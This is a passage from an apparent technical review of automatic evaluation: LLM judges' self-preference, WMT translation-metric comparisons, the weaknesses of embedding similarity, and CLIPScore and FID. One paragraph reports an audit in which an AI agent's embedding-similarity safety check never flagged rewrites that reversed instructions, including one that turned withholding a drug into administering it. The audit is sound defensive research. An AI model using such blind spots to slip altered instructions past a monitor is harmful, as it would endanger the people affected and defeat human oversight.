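Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges favoured their own answers,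 by an average of 1.22 positions out of eight. The preference persisted when the researchers removed the grading criteria, and it fell by 0.09 positions when they named the model that wrote each answer. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether judges that prefer their own answers do so because the answers are their own. A judge that cannot solve a maths problem will often fail to spot that its own answer is wrong, but it may do the same with another model's wrong answer. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge voted for itself. They then replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model, measured the probability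 that the judge voted for the replacement, and counted only the excess of the first probability over the second as self-preference.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33%, 5 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. But on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65%, and 23 points of that remained after the control. More of the effect tended to remain in larger models. These judges are at least one generation older than those of Ansari and colleagues, and for open-ended tasks, other models provided the reference judgement of which answer was better.

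The two results are compatible. Suppose a model consistently identifies a certain drug as the right treatment. It will recommend the drug when it writes an answer, and reward that recommendation when it judges one, whoever wrote it. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same answer, so their method counts this as self-preference. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes much of it. That control is essential for testing whether models recognise and favour their own writing. It matters less for choosing between systems, because the judge's own system gets an unearned advantage either way.

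The effect also varies between models and tasks. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had also written summaries. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested large judges on the output of smaller models from the same family. Gemma gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did, and Llama gave its family one 2.6 points higher, but Qwen gave its family one 2.8 points lower. Using a judge from a family that is not under test is a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them.

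### Damaging and rewording on purpose

Another kind of test needs no ratings. The tester makes a change to a good output whose effect on quality is known, then compares the scores before and after. The score should fall if the change does damage, such as a wrong date, a deleted negation or a swapped name, and stay about the same if the change is a harmless rewording. BLEU fails this test on the bridge summary, where it gave a higher score to the copy with the wrong month than to the one with "till" for "until". Over many such changes, a useful summary figure is how often the reworded version scores higher than the damaged one.

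Judges can be tested in the same way. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which long medical answers kept their high scores even after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. The simplest harmless change is to swap the order of two summaries, which cannot affect which is better. When Zarei and colleagues did this with summaries of equal length and allowed no ties, the verdict reversed in 24% of pairs for the most consistent combination of judge and prompt and in 53% for the least consistent. In most cases the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion first cut inconsistent verdicts by 44 to 65%. A judge that passes such a test may still consistently prefer the worse summary.

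In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) test metrics on deliberately damaged text instead of against human ratings. They prompt a language model to rewrite reference texts at six levels, from 0, a faithful paraphrase, to 5, severe fabrication. The level serves as the quality label, so a good metric's scores fall as the level rises. To check the method, they rank a set of metrics by how well each tracks the damage and again by how well each tracks human ratings, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

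For questions about regional knowledge in Czech and Slovak, this correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, depending on the prompt and the model used to do the damage. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 for summaries and from 0.28 to 0.49 for English–Czech translation. For Czech–Ukrainian translation it was 0.79 or above, but partly because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore failed on both kinds of data and was easy to rank last.

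Even the high figures need some caution. The rankings contain seven metrics, each in several configurations, and variants of one metric are hardly independent evidence. The labels record how much damage the prompt specified, but the model may have done more or less, especially in languages it handles less well. The range of quality is also far wider than in most real comparisons, and it is easier to tell a paraphrase from a fabrication than to tell two competent summaries apart. Eigler and colleagues add that a metric may share training data with the model that did the damage, and that a new task or language may still need a small set of human ratings to show that the method works there.

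## When a reference answer exists, do cheap proxies match people as well as judges do?

Translation has the longest record on this question because WMT has compared automatic scores with human ratings of the same translations for well over a decade. The evidence against overlap scores grew for most of that time.

In the 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, the metric's scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of people who read only the English translations, and at 0.96 with those of bilingual readers. But the comparison covered three commercial systems and two human translators, so quality varied far more than it does between two versions of one system.

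In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn objected that BLEU hardly restricts word order. In the bridge example, "Councillors voted to shut the crossing until June" and "until June shut to crossing the voted councillors" each share the same three words and one word pair with the reference, so BLEU gives them the same score. The researchers also described an evaluation in which the system that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

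Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in 2020 that a few very bad systems alone could produce a high correlation between metric scores and human ratings. Such systems are easy to identify with any metric, and agreement on the others was often much lower. They recommended comparing systems in pairs, and *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) did so, using the difference between two systems' scores as its basic unit. The title of the WMT organisers' 2022 findings paper included the advice "Stop Using BLEU". By then, trained metrics such as COMET agreed with people better.

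By 2024, overlap scores looked nearly useless for judging single translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that the overlap score chrF had a within-item accuracy of 0.431 on that year's English–German data. A dummy metric that gave all translations of a text the same score got 0.429, and GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge, got 0.507.

### WMT25: ahead on single translations, behind on systems

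The order changed in 2025. Lavie and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for 16 language pairs, 14 of which had references written from scratch by professional translators. Around 20 systems translated each text. The table shows averages over the 14 pairs with references, using within-item accuracy for single translations and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. An uninformative metric has a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.5.

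| Method | Sees the reference | Single translations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 | yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| TASER without reference | no | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| GEMBA-v2, a judge built on GPT-4.1 mini | no | 0.533 | 0.811 |
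| GPT-4.1 with a standard prompt | no | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 with the same prompt | no | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | no | 0.193 | 0.509 |

Like BERTScore, YiSi-1 matches words by their embeddings and gives rare words more weight. It agreed best with people on single translations, followed by chrF, a metric from 2015. GPT-4.1 was far behind, and Claude 4 was much further behind. On whole translation systems, GPT-4.1 agreed best with people, chrF trailed it by 0.06, and COMET-22 trailed chrF by 0.08. COMET-22 did poorly partly because developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on metrics like it.

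Lavie and colleagues call the result for single translations surprising and say it needs further analysis. The possible causes they list are harder and longer texts, fewer texts per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality.

### Ties can make a good judge look worse than chance

The way judges give scores probably explains much of their poor result. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only on pairs that people also scored equally, and its 0.193 is roughly the share of such pairs. A metric that ranked the translations at random, without ties, would get half of the remaining pairs right and score about 0.40, which is higher than Claude 4's 0.352.

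Claude 4 probably scored worse than a coin on translations because it often gives several of them the same round number, not because it judges them badly, since it was one of the best at ranking systems. Suppose people tie 19 of 100 pairs and rank the other 81. A proxy that never ties and ranks two thirds of the 81 correctly scores 0.54. A judge that ties 60% of all pairs, but is right four times in five when it ranks a pair that people also ranked, scores only 0.37. Tie calibration cannot help the judge, since it can turn small differences into ties but cannot break existing ones. Averaging over hundreds of texts does help, because averages of many round numbers rarely tie, which would explain why the same judges do so well on systems.

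Ties had hurt judges less in the earlier English–German data, where people gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs in 2022 and about 43% in 2024, going by the dummy metric's score. Those ratings used MQM, while most of the 2025 ratings used error span annotation, where raters set the score on a slider and exact ties are rarer. The organisers also had people rate only the half of the texts whose translations differed most. They measured difference with chrF, so the selection may have made the translations easier for overlap scores to tell apart.

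The tie explanation is an inference from the published averages. But GEMBA-v2 beat GPT-4.1 by 0.044 on single translations while using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which supports the idea that the scoring method matters.

### The missing reference and other explanations

The standard-prompt judges also had less information than chrF, because their prompt contained no reference. TASER ran both with and without references, and with them it was 0.050 better on single translations and 0.013 better on systems. Improvements of that size would close most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and chrF.

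However, the reference may not explain all of TASER's improvement. Two language pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references, yet the version designed to use them still scored 0.528 on those pairs, compared with 0.493 for the reference-free version. Some of the difference must come from something else, perhaps the prompts. The trained metric MetricX-25 scored only 0.015 higher with references than without.

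Longer texts are a weaker explanation. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) found that as paragraphs gained sentences, metrics became more accurate on single paragraphs and no less accurate on systems. The 2024 texts were also mostly paragraphs, and chrF did badly on them.

Harder texts can explain why overlap scores recovered, because agreement with people tends to rise when quality varies more. But that wider variation should also have helped the judges, so it does not explain why they fell behind.

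The choice of statistic made little difference to the ranking of systems. When Lavie and colleagues replaced soft pairwise accuracy with plain pairwise accuracy, GPT-4.1's score stayed at 0.849 and chrF's fell from 0.789 to 0.783. They did not run a similar check for single translations, where the statistic is more likely to matter.

### How good were the human ratings?

A judge could also lose because the people it is compared with made mistakes. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25, two for each of 300 texts. They then tested how often other raters picked the same translation of each pair as these experts, based on the errors that each rater marked:

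| Rater | Agreement with experts on the better translation |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 75.3% |
| Untrained raters with good English | 65.0–68.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with five different prompts | 53.7–60.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric | 58.3% |
| WMT's own raters | 42.7% |

WMT's raters found only 12.3% of the errors that the experts marked, while another expert found 46.8%. A rater who marks no errors in either translation has not picked a winner, which presumably explains how agreement fell below 50%. The comparison somewhat favours the other human groups, because they used the same marking scheme as the experts and WMT's raters did not, and it covers only one language pair. Even so, the official standard in that pair agreed with experts less than the prompted judges did.

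Random errors in human ratings reduce every metric's agreement with those ratings. When agreement is measured by accuracy with ties, the errors lower it more for a coarse judge than for a fine-grained proxy. Suppose two translations are equally good, but a rater using a slider gives one 82 and the other 87. A judge that gives both 85 is counted as wrong. An overlap metric almost never produces ties, so it will match the rater's ordering about half the time by luck.

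### WMT26: the judges move ahead

The WMT organisers repeated the comparison in 2026, and the subtitle of their findings paper, which Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists in the conference programme, is "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces part of the results. They are averages over eight language pairs, including English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi:

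| Method | Sees the reference | Single translations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a BLEU variant that counts word pieces | yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |

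On single translations, the best judges now led chrF by about 0.13, although they still had no reference. In Tencent's own table, however, the judge built on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, was below chrF on both measures and well below it on single translations. This contradicts Tencent's summary that all evaluators based on language models clearly outperform conventional metrics.

Overlap scores kept part of what they had regained in 2025. At the system level, chrF was only 0.034 behind the best judge, and both chrF and spBLEU beat COMET-22, as they had the year before. Overlap scores are also far cheaper than judges. Garland and Berger (2026) report in *Pterodactyl* that their judge, built on GPT-5.4, used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens to score the official test set. That would cost about $243 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

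### What changed between the two years

The figures for single translations are not comparable between the two years, because the organisers replaced within-item accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson. Dilanni and Deutsch, who proposed this statistic, take every pair of translations of the same text and compute two differences, one between the human scores and one between the metric's scores. They then put the pairs from all texts into one list and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two columns of differences. Each pair goes in twice, once in each direction, so both columns have a mean of zero and the formula simplifies to

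r = Σ dʰdᵐ / √(Σ(dʰ)² × Σ(dᵐ)²)

where dʰ is a human difference and dᵐ the metric's difference for the same pair.

The change can reverse the order of a judge and a proxy. Suppose people give three translations of one text 92, 88 and 35. A judge gives them 90, 90 and 40, and an overlap score gives them 0.62, 0.58 and 0.57. The results are:

| | Accuracy with ties | Pairwise difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|
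| Judge | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Overlap score | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The judge loses a third of its accuracy because it gives the two good translations the same score. This tie barely lowers its correlation with human ratings, since people also saw little difference between the two. The overlap score's correlation suffers more because it rates the bad translation almost as high as a good one.

Dilanni and Deutsch found the same tendency in real data. For each type of translation error, they built an artificial metric that perfectly detected that type and no other. Their statistic tended to rank the metrics for serious errors highest, while accuracy with ties tended to favor those for frequent errors. Their statistic was also better at placing human raters at the top. When they entered two further rounds of human ratings for the 2023 English–German data as if they were metrics, the ratings came first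 and second under the new statistic, compared with fifth and eighth under accuracy with ties. However, a single extreme score can distort the new statistic more than accuracy with ties.

The new statistic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the 2024 English–German data, GEMBA-ESA beat chrF under both statistics, by 0.319 to 0.192 under the new one. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues at the AI company Cohere (2026) also found judges ahead under the old statistic, using human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. A GPT-5.4 judge reached 50.6%, or 51.0% when its separate fluency and accuracy scores were averaged, compared with 44.9% for xCOMET and 43.7% for spBLEU.

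Kocmi and colleagues say that this confirms the WMT25 results. It agrees with the 2025 ranking of systems, but they measured single translations, and for those WMT25 found the opposite. Their ratings are internal, and they do not report the share of human ties. If people tied about 43% of the pairs, as in the 2024 English–German data, spBLEU did hardly better than a dummy metric.

Human rating also changed in 2026, when raters saw three translations of the same document side by side instead of one at a time, according to the task description from WMT (2026). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Contrastive ESA* on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one professional. Showing three translations together cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17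 points on the 100-point scale. But when the same rater scored a translation twice, the scores were no closer together than with the one-at-a-time method.

That modest reduction in noise should, by itself, raise all correlations by about the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. Side-by-side rating could still change the order if it changes which errors people notice, since a mistranslated phrase is easier to spot next to a correct version. If raters working on one translation at a time had missed such errors in 2025, judges that caught them would have got no credit. Zouhar and colleagues also found a small contrast effect, in which translations scored slightly lower when a better one was on the screen. Before the results came out, Garland and Berger noted that nobody knew how the new method would affect them.

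WMT (2026) also announced that its references would be machine translations corrected by people, or synthetic translations, instead of translations written from scratch. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so overlap scores may favour that system and similar ones. But its wording may also be closer to good machine translations in general, which would help the proxies. The top judges did not use references, so this change affected only the proxies.

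Finally, the judges were newer. The choice of model seems to matter a lot, since in the same table the gap between the Llama judge and Gemini 3.6 Flash on single translations (0.226) is larger than the gap between chrF and Gemini.

The published results cannot separate these causes. The 2025 translations and ratings are public, so researchers could apply the new statistic to the old scores and then run the newer judges on the old translations. If GPT-4.1 overtook chrF in the first test, the new statistic would explain much of the reversal.

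### When overlap scores agree with people

The quality of the reference has a large effect. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which people rated the reference above every system with pairs in which several systems beat it, such as English–Russian and Czech–German. In the second group, agreement with people on systems was lower by 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.163 for YiSi-1, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Several weaker judges did better in the second group. The groups contain different languages, so other differences may contribute, but the result fits the earlier point that a translation may differ from the reference because it is better.

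Overlap scores are also more reliable when the difference between two systems is large. Using the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues estimated how big a difference has to be before there is an 80% chance that human ratings show a significant difference too:

| Method | Difference needed for 80% confidence about human ratings | Difference needed for 80% confidence that the metric's own result is not chance |
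|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 points | 0.87 points |
| chrF | 2.8 points | 0.66 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |

A one-point BLEU gain would therefore usually pass a significance test on BLEU scores, but it is much weaker evidence that people would see an improvement. The thresholds come from data pooled across 14 language pairs, so they are only a rough guide for any single pair.

When nearly all outputs are good, a proxy's scores depend more on differences in wording. Kocmi and colleagues had people check one strong system's output on two test sets. In nine widely spoken languages, 15.8% of WMT24 segments contained a major error, compared with 24.0% of WMT26 segments. They warn that on WMT24, the easier set, differences in xCOMET scores depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on actual errors. The same should apply to overlap scores.

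The kind of failure also matters. Some systems in WMT25 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, and people gave many of these translations less than 10 points out of 100. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric detected such failures, using the F score (which combines precision and recall) at the metric's best threshold. For English–Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude 4 73%, but chrF only 17%. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the second rater reached 98%, chrF 80% and Claude 4 77%. So many of the Arabic translations were failures that the source-only sentinel reached 76%, which means Claude 4 had detected almost nothing. Even a strong judge can therefore miss such failures, especially in dialects and smaller languages. Kocmi and colleagues also report that their judge was weak on some languages with little training data.

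Outside translation, overlap scores do best when the answer is short and factual. CUS-QA, a 2025 benchmark, contains questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, with reference answers written by native speakers. When overlap scores were used to rank systems, their correlation with human judgements of correctness was above 0.85, but it was lower for single answers. Many of the answers contain names, which are hard to paraphrase, so a correct answer usually shares its most important word with the reference. However, a wrong answer can also get credit for containing the right name, as "Prague, not Brno" would if the reference were "Brno".

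Summaries are harder to score by overlap, because two good summaries may contain different facts as well as different words. In the resampling study by Wei and Jia, ROUGE disagreed with human judgments of summarisers roughly twice as often as BLEU disagreed with human judgments of translation systems. Current summarisers are probably closer to one another in quality than the ones in that study.

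## What does embedding similarity capture, and what does it miss?

Overlap scores don't detect shared meaning when the wording differs. Cosine similarity between embeddings can, but it mostly measures whether two texts are about the same topic. A summary that says a bridge will reopen in July can therefore score as similar to one that says June, even though the dates conflict.

### What training brings together

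Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Alongside each pair the model gets negatives, texts that do not belong. If s⁺ is the cosine between the matching texts and s₁ … sₖ are the cosines with k negatives, a standard loss is

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)) )

where τ is a small constant, such as 0.05. Training reduces the loss by pulling matching texts together and pushing negatives away.

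The choice of negatives determines which differences the model has to learn. Negatives are often the other texts in the same training batch, so nearly all are about something else. Suppose the matching texts have a cosine of 0.80 and the only negative, a notice about a museum, has 0.30. The loss is then 0.00005, so further training would gain almost nothing. If the negative were a copy of the matching text with the wrong month and a cosine of 0.78, the loss would be 0.51. Some training sets include such hard negatives, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

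Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, mathematically derives the link between embedding similarity and topic for an older kind of embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector. The derivation assumes that every document mixes several topics and that each word is a random draw from that mixture. Under an ideal embedding, two words with proportional probabilities across the topics get identical vectors, and the average of a document's word vectors reflects only its mix of topics. "June" and "July" would be almost interchangeable, and word order would not matter. Current embedding models read words in order and in context, so the theory describes at most a tendency in them.

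Benchmarks have done little to correct that tendency. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the human similarity ratings in a widely used test set also rest mainly on topic. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) adds that a single embedding also mixes in style, register and length, so cosine similarity can change for reasons unrelated to the quality someone wants to measure.

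### A changed number, a negation, a swapped name

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on sentences whose meaning they had changed by rule. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" has the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the altered version "The tiger bites the snake". A model fails if the altered version scores at least as close to the original as the paraphrase does.

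| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 31% |
| Adding a negation | 29% |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 21% |
| Deleting a detail | 10% |
| Using a more general word | 9% |

The models were right more often than not, but their success depended heavily on how the paraphrases were worded. The best models scored above 0.95 on a combined accuracy measure when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original. When the wording varied more, the best model scored 0.80 and most scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Cosine similarity falls when either the wording or the meaning changes, and a faithful paraphrase often changes far more words than a reversal of meaning does.

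Embedding similarity can stay high when a rewrite breaks the meaning, which can make a safety check useless. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a component of an AI agent system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings drops below 0.60. Across 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, the similarity never fell below 0.83, so the alarm never went off. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so moving the threshold would have helped very little.

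The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would give 0.5. For rewrites that changed a quantity, the AUC was 0.16 in one test set and 0.07 in the other, so the wrong instructions usually scored higher than the faithful ones.

Embeddings can carry some information about negation. Frias also built a test in which reversals and paraphrases changed about the same number of words. The two best of nine encoder set-ups separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, though the one in the audited system was near chance. Turning the cosine into a decision is difficult, because the best threshold moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how much of the wording had changed. The original check was still no better than chance when it used one of the two best encoders. The test is small, with ten pairs per condition,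 and all of the material comes from one project.

Small changes also get diluted in longer texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine of 0.98 with a copy that added "not", and 0.96 with a slightly reworded copy that kept the meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 275 languages by checking whether a translation was closer to the original English than to an altered version. Accuracy was 15 to 16% lower for paragraphs with one altered sentence than for single sentences. Negation was the easiest change to detect in this test, but among the hardest for Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that the right answer in *ALEE* was the exact original of the altered sentence, so its wording did not put it at a disadvantage.

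Embedding similarity may be weakest on numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The right answer was closer to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That test requires some arithmetic as well as attention to the digits. But *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) only compared numbers with each other, and in 19 of 24 models similarity followed their written form more than their value. For example, 1999 is closer to 1990 than to 2000 in written form.

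A text can also be wrong throughout and still stay on topic. For example, an invented biography of a computer scientist often names roughly the right field. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared language models' answers about researchers with correct biographies. Answers that a judge accepted as showing real knowledge of the person averaged 0.88 in similarity and the rest averaged 0.80, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

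### Replacing a translation metric with Gemini embeddings

Even a poor translation usually covers the same topic as its source, so the cosine similarity between their embeddings is almost certain to be high. The translation company Welocalize had used a trained metric from the COMET family to decide which translated segments could skip human review, then replaced it with the cosine between Gemini embeddings of the source and the translation. *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on 10,000 segments from six clients. Human annotators had accepted 41% of these segments.

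The cosine similarities clustered between 0.94 and 0.99, averaging 0.951 for acceptable segments and 0.947 for the others. Their AUC was 0.627, which is poor, but COMET, the trained metric they replaced, reached only 0.631.

The researchers first suspected that a few dimensions dominated the similarity scores, and five of the 1,536 did account for 24.9% of the total cosine similarity. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of segments (r² = 0.9991), because these dimensions have nearly the same value in every text and so add nearly the same amount to every cosine. Stretching the scores over a wider range would not change the AUC either, since it depends only on their order.

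A learned calibration head helped. The researchers trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, on 7,000 of the segments. Its inputs were the cosine, normalised versions of it, and surface features of the text. On the other 3,000 segments it reached an AUC of 0.751, and the surface features contributed more than the cosines. For the best client, the share of words that could skip review rose from 14.4% to 34.8%. But only two of the six clients met the company's conditions for using it, compared with one for the plain cosine.

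Some of that gain may come from telling clients apart. Annotators accepted 27% of one client's segments and 78% of another's. Scoring each segment by its client's acceptance rate alone would give an AUC of about 0.60. Surface features could pick up part of this difference, and the training and test segments came from the same clients. A test on a new client would show how much of the gain carries over.

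### Experts pick the odd one out

In translation, the two texts are supposed to say the same thing. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, studied whether two comments express the same idea, which is a looser kind of similarity. Teachers and language models had commented on maths lessons and student essays. Experienced educators compared three comments on the same material and picked the one that differed most in substance, for example in what the student was told to revise.

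The researchers compared these choices with 36 automatic measures, including 16 embedding models. Except for judges, which answered the question directly, they had to convert similarities into probabilities. The probability that comment A is the odd one out is the similarity between B and C, divided by the sum of all three similarities. The Hellinger distance then compares the measure's probabilities qᵢ with the experts' choices pᵢ:

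H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

It is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for none. These are the averages:

| Method | Maths reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Topic models, which describe each text as a mix of themes, did little better than guessing, perhaps because topic is of little use when all three comments are about the same lesson.

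The result for embeddings is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because the conversion to probabilities gives poor scores to any measure whose similarities bunch together. Suppose B and C have a cosine of 0.95, and A has 0.80 with each of them. The embedding clearly separates A from the other two, but the conversion gives A a probability of only 0.95/2.55, or 37%. If the expert also chose A, the distance is 0.62, only slightly better than the 0.65 for a uniform guess. An embedding model could therefore pick the right comment every time and still score near the baseline.

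Other results in the paper do suggest a real weakness. Removing the strongest shared components from the vectors, which should spread the cosines out, left the embeddings near the baseline on the maths data. In a single hand-picked example, the researchers also took two comments with very low similarity and rewrote them in a more formal style without changing the content. The comments' similarity rose by 17 to 82% in five embedding models, while the scores of two judges changed by 2 to 5%.

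The judges were also far from expert level. GPT-4.1 matched the majority choice on 71% of the maths triplets that the educators found easy and 44% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 33%.

### Is a distant idea a new idea?

Researchers also use embedding distance to measure novelty, assuming that a new idea lies far from familiar ones. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested this assumption against 25,139 sets of expert ratings. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints, and asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals for their own paper from 1 to 9.

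One embedding measure of novelty is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a hypothesis and the description of the puzzle. In a test on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, it picked the one a scientist had rated more novel about as often as chance would. Measures based on word overlap and on how improbable the text is under a language model did no better.

When judges rated one hypothesis at a time, their ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion, because the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. When the researchers turned the novelty ratings into choices between pairs, the judges were right in only 30 to 43% of cases, presumably because ties counted as misses. Judges that compared the two hypotheses directly were right in 53 to 61%, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question.

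Expectations should be modest, since independent reviewers of conference papers agree on the better of two submissions only 61% of the time. But a 14-billion-parameter model trained on biologists' preferences reached 69% for novelty in biology, so the ratings contain a learnable pattern.

Distance from the puzzle may be the wrong distance to measure. Bao and colleagues also measured the cosine between each AI hypothesis and the hypotheses in the rater's own paper, and this did track expert opinion. For the same scientist, a hypothesis with a cosine 0.1 higher got about 0.3 points less for novelty and 0.3 points more for probability of being true.

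### Images: CLIPScore and Fréchet Inception Distance

CLIPScore, introduced by Hessel and colleagues in 2021, applies the same idea to a picture and a text. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions from the web to make each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch. The score is 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings. On one standard dataset, its Kendall correlation with expert ratings of captions was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, which, unlike CLIPScore, needs reference captions.

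CLIPScore has weaknesses similar to those of text embeddings. The Winoground test of 2022 consists of 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions in each set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A standard CLIP model matched everything correctly in 8% of the sets, below the 17% expected by chance, while people managed 86%. VQAScore, from 2024, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text. It agreed with human ratings better than CLIPScore did, especially for prompts that combine several objects and relations. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, the 2026 paper that compared running times, pairs a correct but unusual image with a typical-looking one that gets a detail wrong. CLIPScore often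 gives the wrong image a higher score, and model judges are not fully reliable either.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores a whole set of generated images. It embeds them and a set of real images with Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets of vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

In one dimension, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 gets 0.25. So does one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, whose images are centred correctly but too alike. The score therefore can't be used to tell which fault a generator has. It also doesn't depend on the prompts, so attaching the same images to the wrong prompts would not change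 it.

FID has matched human judgments poorly. Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that no existing metric correlated strongly with human ratings of realism, and that FID underrated diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator at the time. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues cut short the refinement steps of one generator. More than nine in ten human preferences were for the full version, but FID gave the shortened one a better score.

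### Where a cosine is enough

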